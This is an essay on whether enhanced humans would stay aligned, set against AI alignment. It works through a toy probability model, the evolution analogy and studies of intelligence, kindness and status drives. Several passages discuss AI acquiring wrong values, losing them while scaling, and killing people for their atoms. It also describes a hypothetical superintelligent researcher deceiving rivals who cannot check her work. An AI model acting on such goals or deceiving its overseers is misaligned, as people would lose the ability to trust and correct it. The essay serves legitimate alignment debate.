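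If much smarter humans stayed kind, how strongly that would count as evidence about AI depends on what kept their values in place. If they stayed kind because the sight of suffering kept setting off an inborn reaction, their success is weak evidence about a machine without that reaction. But perhaps they stayed kind because anyone who cares about something and can plan ahead will avoid becoming a person who doesn't care about it. A machine that had good values and could plan would have the same reason to protect its values.

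Some readers of Bostrom doubted that the human case would be encouraging. A commenter under *Superintelligence 14* noted that brain injuries can change a person's character dramatically, and feared that extra abilities would destabilise an emulated mind. The commenter thought an engineered AI that had been tested for years might be safer to enhance, because its designers could trace its values and safeguards. That is nearly the opposite of MIRI's advice. But the commenter was imagining an AI whose design somebody could read, and today's trained networks don't have such a design.

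We can also study whether AI keeps its values by looking at AI directly rather than at humans. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, does this in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when an AI's abilities suddenly leap ahead and the methods that kept it aligned stop working. Pope compared eight alignment techniques with eleven recent advances in AI capability and expected none of the advances to ruin any of the techniques. For example, a new network design might require engineers to retune how they train a model on human ratings, but it wouldn't make that training useless. This is more direct evidence about AI than anything we could learn from people. However, the advances were small compared with a leap to superintelligence, and a technique can appear to keep working without showing us what a system ultimately cares about.

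### An example with invented numbers

Some arithmetic shows why the two tasks need separate estimates. Let *a* be the chance that an AI acquires good values, and let *s* be the chance that, if it does, those values survive scaling (the AI's growth into something far more capable). The chance of ending up with an aligned AI is then *a* × *s*. All the numbers below are invented and are not estimates for real systems.

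Suppose someone puts *s* at 0.5, then becomes convinced that enhanced humans would keep their values. If she thinks this evidence applies fully to AI, she might raise *s* to 0.9. If she thinks brains and machines differ so much that only a quarter of that 0.4 gain transfers, she would raise it to 0.6.

| Chance that good values go in (*a*) | Before the human case (*s* = 0.5) | A quarter of the gain transfers (*s* = 0.6) | All of the gain transfers (*s* = 0.9) |
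|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.72 |

The same lesson about humans adds 4 percentage points in the top row and 32 in the bottom row if all of it transfers, but only 1 and 8 if a quarter of it does. In general, an increase in *s* raises the product by *a* times that increase, and the product can never exceed *a*. So someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of getting good values into an AI cannot put the chance of success above 10%, however good the results with enhanced humans are. Her estimate could nearly double, from 5% to 9%, and she would still have good reason to want a halt.

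Pessimists who suspect that today's language models never cared about anybody are claiming that *a* is low, so an argument about how well humans keep their values does not address this worry.

MIRI can use the same arithmetic to answer jdp's charge. Suppose that greater intelligence is as dangerous to a human's values as to an AI's, so that *s* is 0.5 for both. If a carefully chosen volunteer has a 0.9 chance of starting with good values, and an AI has a 0.1 chance, the products are 0.45 and 0.05. MIRI could then prefer the volunteer just because it believes she is much more likely to start with good values. It wouldn't also have to believe that brains are easier to understand or that human values are unusually durable. jdp would dispute the 0.1, citing the language models whose training developers steer with written principles. Soares would reply that being able to predict what humans approve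 of isn't the same as caring about it. Much of the disagreement about enhancement is about *a*, the chance of starting with good values, although people discuss it in terms of minds growing smarter.

The formula treats values as either good or bad, when they might be good in most respects and terrible in one. It also ignores the possibility that an AI begins with bad values and improves as it learns. If *r* is the chance that an AI with bad values improves, the full expression is *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *r*. With *a* at 0.1, *s* at 0.5 and *r* at 0.3, the total is 0.05 + 0.27, or 0.32, most of which comes from the chance of improvement. Anyone who believes that intelligence leads towards moral truth has reason to estimate *r*. The earlier example sets it at zero, as most writers on alignment in effect do.

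Finally, *a* and *s* may be less separate than multiplying them implies. A person who learned kindness through thousands of encounters with people may hold on to it better than one who memorised a rule. Similarly, the method a developer uses to give an AI its values could affect how well those values survive, so it would be wrong to choose the method based on *a* alone.

### How the evolution analogy differs

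Another, older argument uses humans as evidence about AI and usually supports pessimism. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, much as training favours networks that score well. Yet passing on their genes did not become people's main goal. They use contraception, and they like food for its taste. Soares gives the example of ice cream, which people like frozen but not melted, a preference nobody would have predicted from the demands of reproduction. He expects AI to end up caring about similarly odd by-products of its training.

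Humans count as a failure in the evolution analogy, because they don't want what evolution selected for, but as a success in the argument from enhancement, because they want many of the things that we think worth wanting and might go on wanting them as they grow smarter. We can judge them both ways because we are measuring them against different goals.

The two arguments also concern different parts of the product. The evolution analogy is about whether training instills the intended values at all, so it suggests a low *a*, while the argument from enhancement is about whether values last, so it suggests a high *s*. Both could be correct. Training would then usually give an AI the wrong values, and if values in general are durable, and not only the right ones, the AI would keep them.

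Pope thinks we should disregard the evolution analogy. Evolution changes a genome slightly from one generation to the next, and each brain then does its own learning, almost all of which is lost when the person dies. At a conservative two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation, while evolution takes one step. AI developers, by contrast, adjust the network itself throughout its training. Pope adds that each person learns afresh, so our ancestors and people today are separate training runs. The analogy instead treats them as one system that was trained in the ancestral environment and then released into the modern one. A person likes ice cream, for example, because she ate some and found it rewarding. Pope therefore considers learning within one lifetime a much better model of AI training than evolution.

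If he is right, pessimists lose a reason to think that *a* is low, but that doesn't give anyone a reason to think it is high. Defenders of the analogy replied that the details don't have to match, because they use it to show that selecting hard for one thing need not produce a creature that wants that thing, and a single example is enough for that. One case from human history refutes the rule that a mind always wants what its training rewards, just as enhanced humans who stayed aligned would refute the rule that an opaque mind can't keep good values. But neither case can be used to estimate how often AI would go wrong.

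Evolution may not have failed completely, either. In another forum discussion, a participant said that evolution seems to have succeeded in making people pursue social status. People learn what status is, and many of them then use their whole intelligence to get more of it. The participant compared this with what we would like to see in an AI, a learned concept such as goodness guiding everything it plans. Others asked why status should be special when romantic love, curiosity and altruism also took hold. The example gives some hope that a simple training process can get a concept into a mind's goals. It is less reassuring about enhanced humans, because jdp singled out status as a reason to fear them.

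## Reasons to expect enhanced humans to keep their values

The main reason to expect enhanced humans to stay aligned is that they would share other humans' biology, which is the argument Yudkowsky and Soares rely on. Someone who became more intelligent could still love her children, feel embarrassment and pity, and remember the people who taught her to behave. Studies suggesting that smarter people already behave slightly better than others offer some further support.

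### How little would have to change

Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers who are better at noticing when they are fooling themselves. In *Why would making humans smarter help?* they compare today's alignment researchers to alchemists, who could not distinguish feeling close to making gold from knowing how to make it. Enhanced researchers might catch themselves rationalising, and although they would still make many mistakes, they would not be systematically overconfident. This improvement does not require new motives. A physicist could become much better at doubting her own theories without caring less about her neighbours.

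In Yudkowsky and Soares's plan, a large number of enhanced humans would also have years or decades to work after governments shut down the AI companies, so they would not need to become very different from the rest of us.

How closely enhanced humans would still resemble other people depends on the method. Gene editing gives less assurance than embryo selection because many genetic variants affect several traits, so making many edits to raise intelligence could also alter temperament. Engineers would have to find out whether an implant or edits to an emulation had left the person's emotions intact.

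OpenAI proposed using AI to do alignment research. Carlsmith argues that people would plausibly need some success in giving AI human-like values before they could trust it with that work. He suggests that enhanced human researchers, such as emulations, might have those values by default and still be better researchers than any alive today. He also points out that anyone who thinks an AI trusted with this work would fail to solve alignment has to explain why enhanced humans would do better.

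### Three conditions and a concession

Yudkowsky and Soares set three conditions, each of which guards against a different failure. Choosing visibly altruistic people should keep out people of bad character, slow enhancement should let colleagues notice value drift, and a well-designed institution should restrain anyone whose faults appear only once they have power.

All three safeguards could fail. A callous candidate who wants the treatment has a strong incentive to appear altruistic, for example by volunteering at a hospital. Proceeding slowly helps only if someone is monitoring the programme and has the authority to halt it. People of ordinary ability would have to write the institution's first rules, and the much smarter people living under those rules might learn to evade them.

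Yudkowsky and Soares admit that preventing a power grab might not be easy, but they argue that it would be more feasible than having companies grow AI with inhuman drives that nobody understands. That comparison gives MIRI a reason to prefer enhancement, but it doesn't show that enhanced humans would stay decent.

### Whether clever people can look after their own values

Greater intelligence might even help people keep their values. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a LessWrong post about joining brains to computers, argues that people can guide their own development because they have some access to their own minds. For example, a person who notices that she has begun to enjoy giving orders can ask a friend to watch her, or resign. The post predicts that this ability will improve as people become more intelligent and learn more neuroscience and psychology, making their values more stable.

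The author admits that self-knowledge is often not enough. People with depression may know that they want to enjoy their old pleasures again and still be unable to. One patient had an electrode in her brain that produced erotic sensations when she pressed a button, and she kept pressing it until she neglected all her obligations. The author finds this kind of trap less worrying than it sounds, because someone who only presses a button won't take over the world. Losing sympathy for outsiders is more worrying, because a person can do that and remain fully effective.

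People may also have poor access to their own minds to begin with, as the experiment with switched photographs suggests. More intelligence might make them better at noticing the switch, or only better at inventing reasons for a choice they never made. The post offers no experiment that would distinguish between these possibilities.

A commenter on the post thought it was a mistake to rely on kindness, because a kind person who became superintelligent might turn into some sort of utilitarian and decide that the atoms in our bodies would do more good as part of other, happier beings. The commenter would rather trust someone who had a record of keeping promises that went against her own interests, without expecting a reward, and who had made a specific commitment to the people now alive. The author replied that killing people isn't kind to most of them. The author also agreed that commitment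 matters, but had no principled way to select for it.

The commenter compared such a commitment to a long marriage, in which two people may change a great deal and still want to do things together. But spouses usually grow alongside each other. An enhanced person would have to keep caring about people who could no longer follow her work or offer her much intellectual company. Parents care about small children in this way, though they expect the children to catch up.

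### Charity, voting and cars in Sweden

Researchers can test part of MIRI's claim about the motives of the smartest people by checking whether people who score higher on intelligence tests treat others better or worse.

The largest study uses Swedish military records. Between 1969 and 1997, more than 90% of young Swedish men took an intelligence test at 18 or 19, when they enlisted for compulsory service. *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2023) matched the scores of 1.2 million people with later records of whether they gave to charity, voted in the 2009 European election and owned an environmentally friendly car. Clever men tend to have had better-off or more public-spirited parents, so the study also compared twins, who share their parents, within 5,890 pairs.

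| Behaviour | Increase in likelihood per standard deviation of intelligence, everyone | The same, within twin pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Giving to charity | 41% | 26% |
| Voting | 30% | 11% |
| Owning an eco-friendly car | 14% | 13% |

The drop in the twin figures shows that family background accounts for part of the link, especially for voting. Money and schooling don't fully explain the rest, since Elinder and Erixson found that most of the relationship remained after they controlled for such factors. There is probably still some confounding. The researchers identified twins by their parents and date of birth, so the sample includes fraternal twins, who differ in many genes. If some of those genes make a man both smarter and kinder, his kindness would look like an effect of his intelligence.

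These good deeds also require very little sacrifice. A man counted as a giver if he made a single donation of 200 kronor, about $20, in four years. Elinder and Erixson suggest that intelligent people might give more because they understand other people's needs better, but also because they can earn the money back more easily or see more clearly how a generous reputation will benefit them. That last motive might disappear once nobody's opinion could affect them.

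Laboratory games can remove some of these motives. In the dictator game, for example, one person decides how to divide money with a stranger who has no say. In earlier studies using this and similar games, more intelligent participants were sometimes more generous, sometimes less generous, and sometimes no different. The evidence is therefore weakest in the situations that most resemble having unchecked power.

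We can't learn much about exceptional people from the Swedish records either. The highest category on the army's scale started at an IQ of about 126 and included roughly one man in 24, so men with IQs of 130 and 170 received the same score.

Long-term studies of gifted children cover people with higher IQs but have mostly measured success. In the 1920s, the psychologist Lewis Terman began following about 1,500 Californian children, most of whom had IQs of at least 135. He reported that they did better than other children on tests of honesty and grew into mostly healthy, law-abiding adults. However, many of them were nominated by teachers, who may have preferred well-behaved pupils. Terman also wrote letters of recommendation for some of his subjects, which may have helped their careers. A later American project, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, includes people who scored in the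 top 1 in 10,000 as children. Its researchers have published a good deal about the participants' doctorates, patents and incomes, but much less about how they treat other people.

### Cooperation when it pays

Economists have measured cooperation more closely using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) describes a version played by British university students. Each player got 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other got 12. After each round there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play again.

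Defecting against a cooperator gains 2 points immediately but can lose more later. With a 75% chance of continuing after each round, a game lasts four rounds on average. Two steady cooperators can each expect 4 × 48, or 192 points. A player who defects from the start against someone who then stops cooperating can expect 50 + (3 × 25), or 125.

The researchers tested the students' intelligence, sorted them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups without telling them why, and had them play many games against members of their own group. Both kinds of group cooperated about equally often at first. By the end, the higher-scoring groups cooperated 80 to 90% of the time and the lower-scoring groups about 40%. The whole study, which included other games and other ways of sorting people, had 792 participants.

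The cleverer students do not seem to have been kinder. The two groups gave similar answers when asked whether they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice. The lower-scoring students more often defected just after both players had cooperated, which lost them points in the long run. Proto and colleagues interpret this as a failure to stick to a profitable strategy. The higher-scoring students were, if anything, quicker to punish a partner who defected.

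When the researchers lowered the chance of another round to 50%, the higher-scoring groups lost most of their advantage, and cooperation was low in both. Games now lasted two rounds on average, so steady cooperation earned an expected 96 points and early defection 75. This cut the expected benefit of cooperating from 67 points to 21, while trusting a determined defector in the first round still lost 13. By contrast, students who scored high on agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust, cooperated more from the first round. They did so before they could have learned that cooperating earned more points, though the difference faded with experience.

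In a later experiment, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023, *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*) told some players roughly how their test score compared with their partner's. They found that this made the more intelligent players cooperate less, so their less able partners more often got the worst payoff. In another game, both players wanted to agree but preferred different agreements. The more intelligent players tried to force their preferred agreement on partners they knew to be less able, unless the favoured player would get four times as much as the other. The researchers suspect that less able players were more likely to resist such an unequal result, which discouraged the others from trying.

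These results make it harder to infer good character from clever people's cooperation. Cleverer players cooperated when they expected future dealings with someone who could punish defection, and became less cooperative when they learned that their partner was less able. Nearly everyone that enhanced humans dealt with would be less able, and they would know it. However, they might cooperate less because they doubted that their partners would understand the game, which is a milder fault than contempt. The experiments support the part of MIRI's plan that relies on institutions. If a team's rules reward cooperation, more intelligent members should be better at seeing this and acting on it.

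### Callous and manipulative people

Psychologists have also looked for a link between intelligence and the "dark triad" of traits: psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism. Psychopaths lack empathy and remorse, and are superficially charming, impulsive and often criminal. Machiavellians manipulate people coldly, and narcissists feel superior and want to dominate. If such people were usually very intelligent, a programme that enhanced intelligence might seem to be producing more of them.

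Smarter people are no more narcissistic, Machiavellian or psychopathic than other people. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) combined 48 samples with 10,313 participants, leaving out prisoners and psychiatric patients. The average correlations between intelligence and the three traits ranged from −0.05 to 0.03, close to zero. The researchers rejected both the "evil genius" hypothesis, that clever people are more exploitative, and the "compensatory" hypothesis, that less clever people manipulate others to make up for what they lack.

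Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, reached nearly the same result from 143 studies. Machiavellianism and narcissism had no clear relation to intelligence. Psychopathy had a correlation of −0.075 across 34,253 people, so intelligence accounted for about half of one per cent of the differences in psychopathy between them. This small link came from impulsiveness and crime. Charm and manipulation, which are more dangerous in a research institute than impulsive theft, had no relation to intelligence.

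Some smaller datasets suggest a stronger link. Michels pooled the original scores of 966 people from seven studies and found a correlation of −0.32 between intelligence and psychopathy. But the correlation was only about −0.1 within most of the studies, and pooling groups that differ in both traits can produce a much larger correlation than exists within any of them. Michels trusted the full meta-analysis more. The website Clearer Thinking found that intelligence had correlations of −0.20 with narcissism and −0.24 with sadism among 701 people, but almost none with Machiavellianism.

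Clever people may also be better at hiding these traits. Many of the studies used self-report questionnaires, and a manipulative person with a high IQ can easily guess which answers sound bad. Prison samples have a similar problem, because they leave out psychopaths who are clever enough to avoid arrest. Both effects would make intelligent people look less callous than they are, so the true correlation might be zero or slightly positive.

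### A cohort of 1,000

A small correlation between intelligence and kindness offers very little protection, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that 1% of people are dangerously callous, the opposite of kind, and that the correlation is 0.1. Suppose also that both intelligence and kindness follow bell curves and that the relationship between them is the same at every level. The most callous 1% of people are then at least 2.33 standard deviations below the average for kindness.

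People with an IQ of 160 are 4 standard deviations above average in IQ, so their average kindness is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 standard deviations above the population's. To be dangerously callous, one of them has to fall at least 2.33 + 0.4 = 2.73 standard deviations below the group's average. Kindness varies slightly less within this group than in the whole population, and after allowing for that, about 0.3% of the group would fall that low. A thousand such people would therefore still include about three who are dangerously callous, compared with ten in a random thousand.

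| Correlation between intelligence and kindness | Share dangerously callous at an IQ of 160 | Expected number in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.075 | 0.4% | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 0.32 | 0.007% | 0.07 |

The second and fourth rows use Michels's two correlations for psychopathy. If the larger one were right, a very intelligent cohort would be fairly safe without further precautions, but with the smaller one, intelligence would reduce the number of callous people by little more than half.

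The example also describes people who grew up with an IQ of 160, so we can't infer from it what would happen if doctors raised 1,000 ordinary adults, ten of them callous, to that level. If intelligence itself makes people kinder, the treatment might reduce the ten to three. But if intelligence and kindness are correlated because good homes foster both, the treatment would leave all ten as callous as before.

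Choosing people for their character could do much more to exclude the dangerously callous than relying on their intelligence. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* suggests looking for long careers spent helping others and interviewing candidates' friends and relatives. If such checks caught nine in ten dangerously callous people, the expected number would fall from three to 0.3. If they caught only half, one or two would remain.

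One or two callous people need not be a disaster if the programme enhances many people together, as the post also recommends. Universities and hospitals already face the problem of a callous person among hundreds of equally intelligent colleagues.

### Beyond the people anyone has studied

The same formula gives a share of about 1 in 8,500 at an IQ of 300. This seemingly reassuring figure assumes that a faint trend among ordinary people continues in a straight line to 13.3 standard deviations above the average.

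Height shows how badly this can go wrong. Taller men are somewhat stronger on average. But the American Robert Wadlow, the only man to have grown to about 2.7 metres (13.3 standard deviations above the average), needed braces to walk. He died at 22 from an infection caused by one of them.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make AI with brain-like learning safe, gives a similar warning. He sees no obvious correlation between intelligence and wanting to help others. Emmy Noether, one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century, was by his account an all-round good person. William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the invention of the transistor, spent much of his later life arguing that Black people were genetically inferior in intelligence. Two people are too few to establish an average, and Byrnes notes that there are many confounding factors. Even if researchers did establish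 a reliable correlation among humans, he would be very hesitant to extend it far outside the normal range of intelligence.

According to Byrnes, if a mind is within the human range in every respect, we can predict its behaviour from how humans behave. To predict the behaviour of a mind outside that range, we would have to understand how inborn drives and experience combine to produce a person's morals, and nobody yet does. He was writing about machines with human social instincts, but the same distinction applies to modestly and extremely enhanced people.

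## Animal drives and status-seeking in a much smarter person

Whether jdp was right to fear extremely intelligent people with ordinary status drives depends on what a drive is and what happens to it when a person becomes much better at thinking.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge wrote at length about this fear in November 2025. He imagined laboratories selecting and editing embryos to create millions of people a year, with IQs perhaps as high as 300. Society would soon depend on their decisions, so they would have to be aligned, and Millidge thought we already know that humans are not. Humans have selfish drives for self-preservation, power, pleasure and social status, which often conflict with the general good. He concluded that aligning enhanced humans would be harder than aligning AI.

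### Drives and the goals that grow from them

An innate drive is a motivational reaction built by the genome, such as hunger, fear or compassion. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Steven Byrnes divides the brain into two parts to explain how drives lead to goals. The learning part, which includes the cortex, starts out nearly blank and learns from experience. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that the genome specifies. These circuits send reward signals that train the learning part to seek some things and avoid others. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* praises this division as a remarkable synthesis and compares the learning part to an artificial neural network.

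Hunger shows how the two parts work together. When a person is undernourished, a group of neurons in the hypothalamus makes her feel hungry and starts rewarding the cortex for getting food. It also lowers her fertility and her sensitivity to pain. The genome contains nothing about noodle stalls, but if she eats well at one, she learns to want to go back. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) calls such a learned want a desire and says it lasts only while it keeps predicting reward. If the stall hires a terrible cook, she will stop wanting to go there, but she will still get hungry.

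An enhancement that improved only the learning part would therefore leave a person's drives intact but could still change almost any of her goals. MIRI's assurance that enhanced people would have the same basic emotions as everyone else covers only drives. But learning can't easily get rid of a drive. In *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out*, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu say it is practically certain that most humans will never freely starve themselves, give up sex and seek complete solitude, whatever experience seems to teach them.

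Millidge's list mixes drives with learned goals. Byrnes thinks people have an innate drive to avoid injury, and that most learn to avoid death because they understand what they would lose. The wish for power is probably partly learned too, since power helps with almost anything else a person wants. A much smarter person might learn this more thoroughly even if she had no special drive for power.

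### Dominance, prestige and rank

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of status. People have dominance if others defer to them out of fear, as with a school bully, and prestige if others freely defer to them out of admiration for their skill or knowledge, as with a great violinist. The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White set out this distinction in 2001, arguing that prestige arose because people who pleased an expert could stay close enough to learn from her.

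Dominance and prestige both bring influence. In a 2013 experiment led by the psychologist Joey Cheng, small groups of strangers had to agree on which equipment would be most useful to a crew stranded on the moon. Members whom others rated as dominant or prestigious had more say in the group's answer, but only the prestigious ones were better liked.

Evolution would have favoured people who sought status. Lecture slides from the University of Utah (2020) describe a study of 33 non-industrial societies by Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi, in which higher-status men had more reproductive success. It made no clear difference whether their status came from strength, hunting skill, wealth or political influence, so striving for whatever the local culture valued helped men reproduce. The slides suggest that this link has probably disappeared in modern industrial societies, and raise the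 question of whether people now want social success for its own sake.

Rank is positional, so one person can gain it only if someone else loses it, whereas a good enough harvest can feed everyone. If the fifth person in a group of ten rises to second place, three others each drop by one. Enhancing all ten might make them healthier and richer, but it could not move them all up in rank.

Many people care a great deal about their rank relative to others. In 1998, the economists Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published a survey of people at the Harvard School of Public Health. About half would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000 than earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Respondents cared most about their relative position in attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least about their relative position in holidays. A commenter under *Social drives 1* quoted a related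 finding by the psychologist Abraham Tesser and colleagues that someone who outperforms us at a task that matters to us threatens our self-esteem more if we are close to them. This could affect a team of enhanced researchers who had trained together for years, because they would be very close.

Prestige is less strictly positional than rank, because a town can admire both its best baker and its best violinist. There can be many hierarchies of prestige, and a person near the bottom of one may be near the top of another. But someone who wants the whole town to admire her above everyone else is competing for a place only one person can hold.

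### How Byrnes explains status-seeking

Byrnes thinks status is too abstract for the genome to make it a goal directly. Suppose Rita makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks you are stupid. Your brain learned who Rita is, what politics is and how people imply things, and stored it all in patterns the genome could not have predicted. The steering part somehow has to react to the insult without understanding any of these things. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, part of his series on brain-like AI.

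Byrnes's proposed solution relies on brief, involuntary echoes of other people's feelings. If you see a man punched in the stomach, you may cringe slightly, because the thought of him being punched overlaps with the thought of being punched yourself. The steering part can detect this echo without any information about who the man is. He proposes that one circuit uses such echoes to produce four kinds of reward, depending on whether you regard the other person as a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you.

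| | The other person is not thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you like to see them happy and dislike seeing them suffer | Approval Reward: you like them to think well of you and dislike their thinking badly of you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you like to see them suffer | Provocation Reward: you like to pick fights with them |

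Approval Reward is strongest when you and someone who matters to you are paying attention to each other, but just imagining that a friend is impressed with you also gives a faint version of the pleasure of seeing it. Similarly, a person who is afraid of spiders doesn't relax when she closes her eyes, because she still believes a spider is nearby.

*Social drives 2* (Byrnes, 2025) derives several familiar behaviours from this one reward. People seek credit because it is pleasant when someone they have helped feels grateful, and they avoid blame for the corresponding reason. They seek status, or at least prestige, because it is pleasant to be around people who admire them. They follow norms because they want to be the kind of person their friends and idols approve of. For example, a 13-year-old copies the customs of the 17-year-olds she admires and ignores those of 40-year-olds. People feel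 pride when they imagine this approval while alone, and Byrnes suspects that some people imagine it 10,000 times a day without noticing.

Others have proposed that people seek credit or follow norms as a means to prestige, their real goal. Byrnes thinks this is slightly wrong but that both theories usually predict the same behaviour. Their predictions can differ when someone defends a principle although she expects everyone to scorn her for it. She would be making a mistake if she only wanted prestige, but if she is proud of being honest, she is doing what she wants. The difference matters a lot for an enhanced person, because a prestige-seeker would give up her principles as soon as they lost her more admiration than they gained her.

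The account is speculative. Byrnes admits that, as far as he knows, nobody has identified the neurons that would register someone as a friend or an enemy. He finds it elegant that one circuit could explain so much, but says there could just as well have been two, three or seven. A commenter pointed out that approval cannot explain how people first began to punish those who break norms, since nobody would expect approval for it until the practice existed. Byrnes replied that punishment could begin with ordinary conflicts. If Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth keeps arguing for sushi, Alice gets angry with Beth, and onlookers learn that anger at someone shows what a person values. People can then show their friends what they value by getting angry at the right targets.

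*Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, in Emotion Researcher, describes a view held by some philosophers and psychologists that people have dedicated psychological mechanisms for detecting the rules around them, following those rules and punishing anyone who doesn't. If that is right, a person could lose her hunger for admiration and still follow norms. On Byrnes's view, she would probably lose much of her respect for norms as well.

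Approval Reward does not explain dominance, which Byrnes attributes to a separate drive to feel feared. *Social status part 2/2* adds that such drives are much stronger in some people than in others. jdp's phrase "status drives" therefore covers two different dangers. An enhanced person who sought prestige would want to impress people and might flatter or deceive them, while one who sought dominance would want people to be afraid.

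### What greater intelligence does to the same drive

Suppose a treatment makes someone far better at planning but leaves the steering part of her brain unchanged. She might pursue her wants further, they might fade once satisfied, or she might find new ways to satisfy them.

Greater ability lets a person do more about a want, even if she feels it no more strongly. A man who likes winning arguments might annoy his neighbours, but with enough ability he could win arguments with governments. How much a drive's effects grow may depend on whether the person plans around it. The forum participant who said that evolution had succeeded with social status contrasted it with curiosity. Curious people do whatever interests them, and few plan their lives around curiosity, while many people do so around status. If so, greater intelligence would increase the effects of status-seeking more than those of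 curiosity.

Other wants fade once people can easily satisfy them. In the hypothalamus, one group of neurons is active when a person is hungry and another when she is full, and each inhibits the other. A brilliant person who can always afford dinner has no reason to devote her intelligence to food. The desire for admiration might fade in the same way for some people, who stop competing once they feel secure. But nobody has found a similar fullness signal for praise, and success often changes whose praise a person wants. The best chess player in a school may join a national team and rank in the middle of it. Status also depends partly on rank, and people can't all rank highly at once, however productive they become.

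Finally, someone who plans better may find ways to get a reward that have little to do with why the drive evolved. *Social drives 2* describes several that people already use. Someone whose friends disapprove of her can find new friends, or come to see the old ones as enemies so that their disapproval no longer hurts. She can also surround herself with flatterers, or live for the imagined approval of a historical figure such as Socrates. Wanting only to impress Socrates would make her hard to flatter, but it would also make her hard to correct, because he can't tell her when she has misunderstood him.

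All three can happen in one person. She might stop thinking about food and money, pursue fame on a larger scale than anyone before her, and gradually replace honest colleagues with admirers. To predict how enhancement would affect drives, we would have to consider each drive separately.

One forum commenter feared that sadism and the will to power exist in almost everyone, so multiplying these traits would be worse than creating an AI that killed us just to use our atoms. Another replied that people don't seem to become more sadistic as they get smarter and have more options. Clearer Thinking found a small negative correlation between intelligence and sadism, which fits the reply. But that finding is about how much people enjoy cruelty, not how much harm the few who enjoy it could do if they were much smarter.

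### A scientist who wants credit

A biologist of ordinary ability who wants credit for a discovery works weekends, hurries to publish before a rival laboratory, and may describe her results a little too confidently. Other people mostly benefit from her ambition, because she can get credit only by publishing what she knows. If she exaggerates, someone equally able can check her results by repeating the experiment.

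Isaac Newton, one of the ablest people who ever lived, wanted credit for inventing calculus, which Gottfried Leibniz had published first. In 1712 the Royal Society, of which Newton was president, appointed a committee to decide between them. Newton secretly wrote most of its report, which found in his favour, and later published an anonymous review praising it. His desire to come first had not faded even though he was already the most famous natural philosopher in Europe. The desire was ordinary, but his ability and office gave him means of pursuing it that few scientists have.

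A scientist much smarter than Newton might be able to do the same without anyone ever finding out. Her rivals couldn't check her work, and she could send them into years of fruitless research with a few well-chosen suggestions. But she might never do so, because she might care only about being admired by people as able as she is and ignore our opinion the way a teenager ignores the opinions of the middle-aged. She would then lose her reason to cheat us, along with one of her reasons to treat us well.

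If her whole field became more productive, that would help satisfy a desire for gratitude, but not a desire for rank. Suppose that 100 researchers make 10 discoveries a year between them, so that each is first to something about once a decade. If enhancement increased the total to 1,000 discoveries a year, each would be first about ten times a year. A researcher who enjoys being thanked would get much more gratitude, but one who wants to be ahead of the other 99 would be no closer to that, because there would still be only one person at the top.

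In MIRI's plan, the discovery would be a way to align a superintelligence. *Social drives 2* lists things people do when credit-seeking goes wrong, including feigning ignorance of problems, sugar-coating and lying. A researcher who longed to be the one who solved alignment would be tempted to believe too early that she had. Enhancement is meant to cure this overconfidence. An institution could use the wish for credit to reduce this bias by giving its highest honours to people who find mistakes in promising proposals.

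### Drives that restrain people

Compassion, shame and the wish to be liked are animal drives too. In an interview with Scientific American, *The Evolution and Cultivation of Compassion for the Dark Side*, the psychologist Paul Gilbert traces compassion to parental care. Some animals produce hundreds of young and abandon them. Others have fewer and look after them, so they need to notice signs of distress and work out how to respond. Humans came to use these abilities with friends and even strangers.

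Kindness appears early in life. An article from the Association for Psychological Science describes a study in which very young children's pupils shrank both when they helped someone and when they saw someone else do it. This suggests that they wanted the person to be helped, whoever provided the help. The article also cites research by David Rand suggesting that people's first impulse is to help others, but that evidence has since weakened. When 21 laboratories repeated one of Rand's experiments in 2017, people who had to decide quickly were no more generous than people who had to wait.

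Children could not learn good behaviour without such instincts. Adults start teaching children not to hit and to say "please" when they are about one, and *Endogenous alignment*, a forum post, argues that the adults' rewards and punishments work because children already have instincts that make them alignable. Millidge, by contrast, argues that the values we most want to preserve are mainly cultural and often oppose our selfish drives. He may be right that the content of our morality comes from culture. But if Byrnes is right, people adopt their culture's values largely because they want approval, so even a culture that condemned vanity would rely on its members' wish to be well thought of.

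A clever enough person might try to keep the benefits of approval without the restraint. Byrnes notes that a perfectly calculating selfish agent would do at least as well by only acting as if it wanted approval, and only when that benefited it. Some sociopaths are closer to this. He suggests that they feel very little Approval Reward, so they can appeal for pity without the embarrassment that would stop most people. Enhanced humans with ordinary drives would be different, because someone can know that she will never be caught and still feel ashamed. Byrnes compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, where knowing that the spider can't get out doesn't immediately remove the fear. He is less sure that the restraint would last, since a person may learn from experience that nobody finds out.

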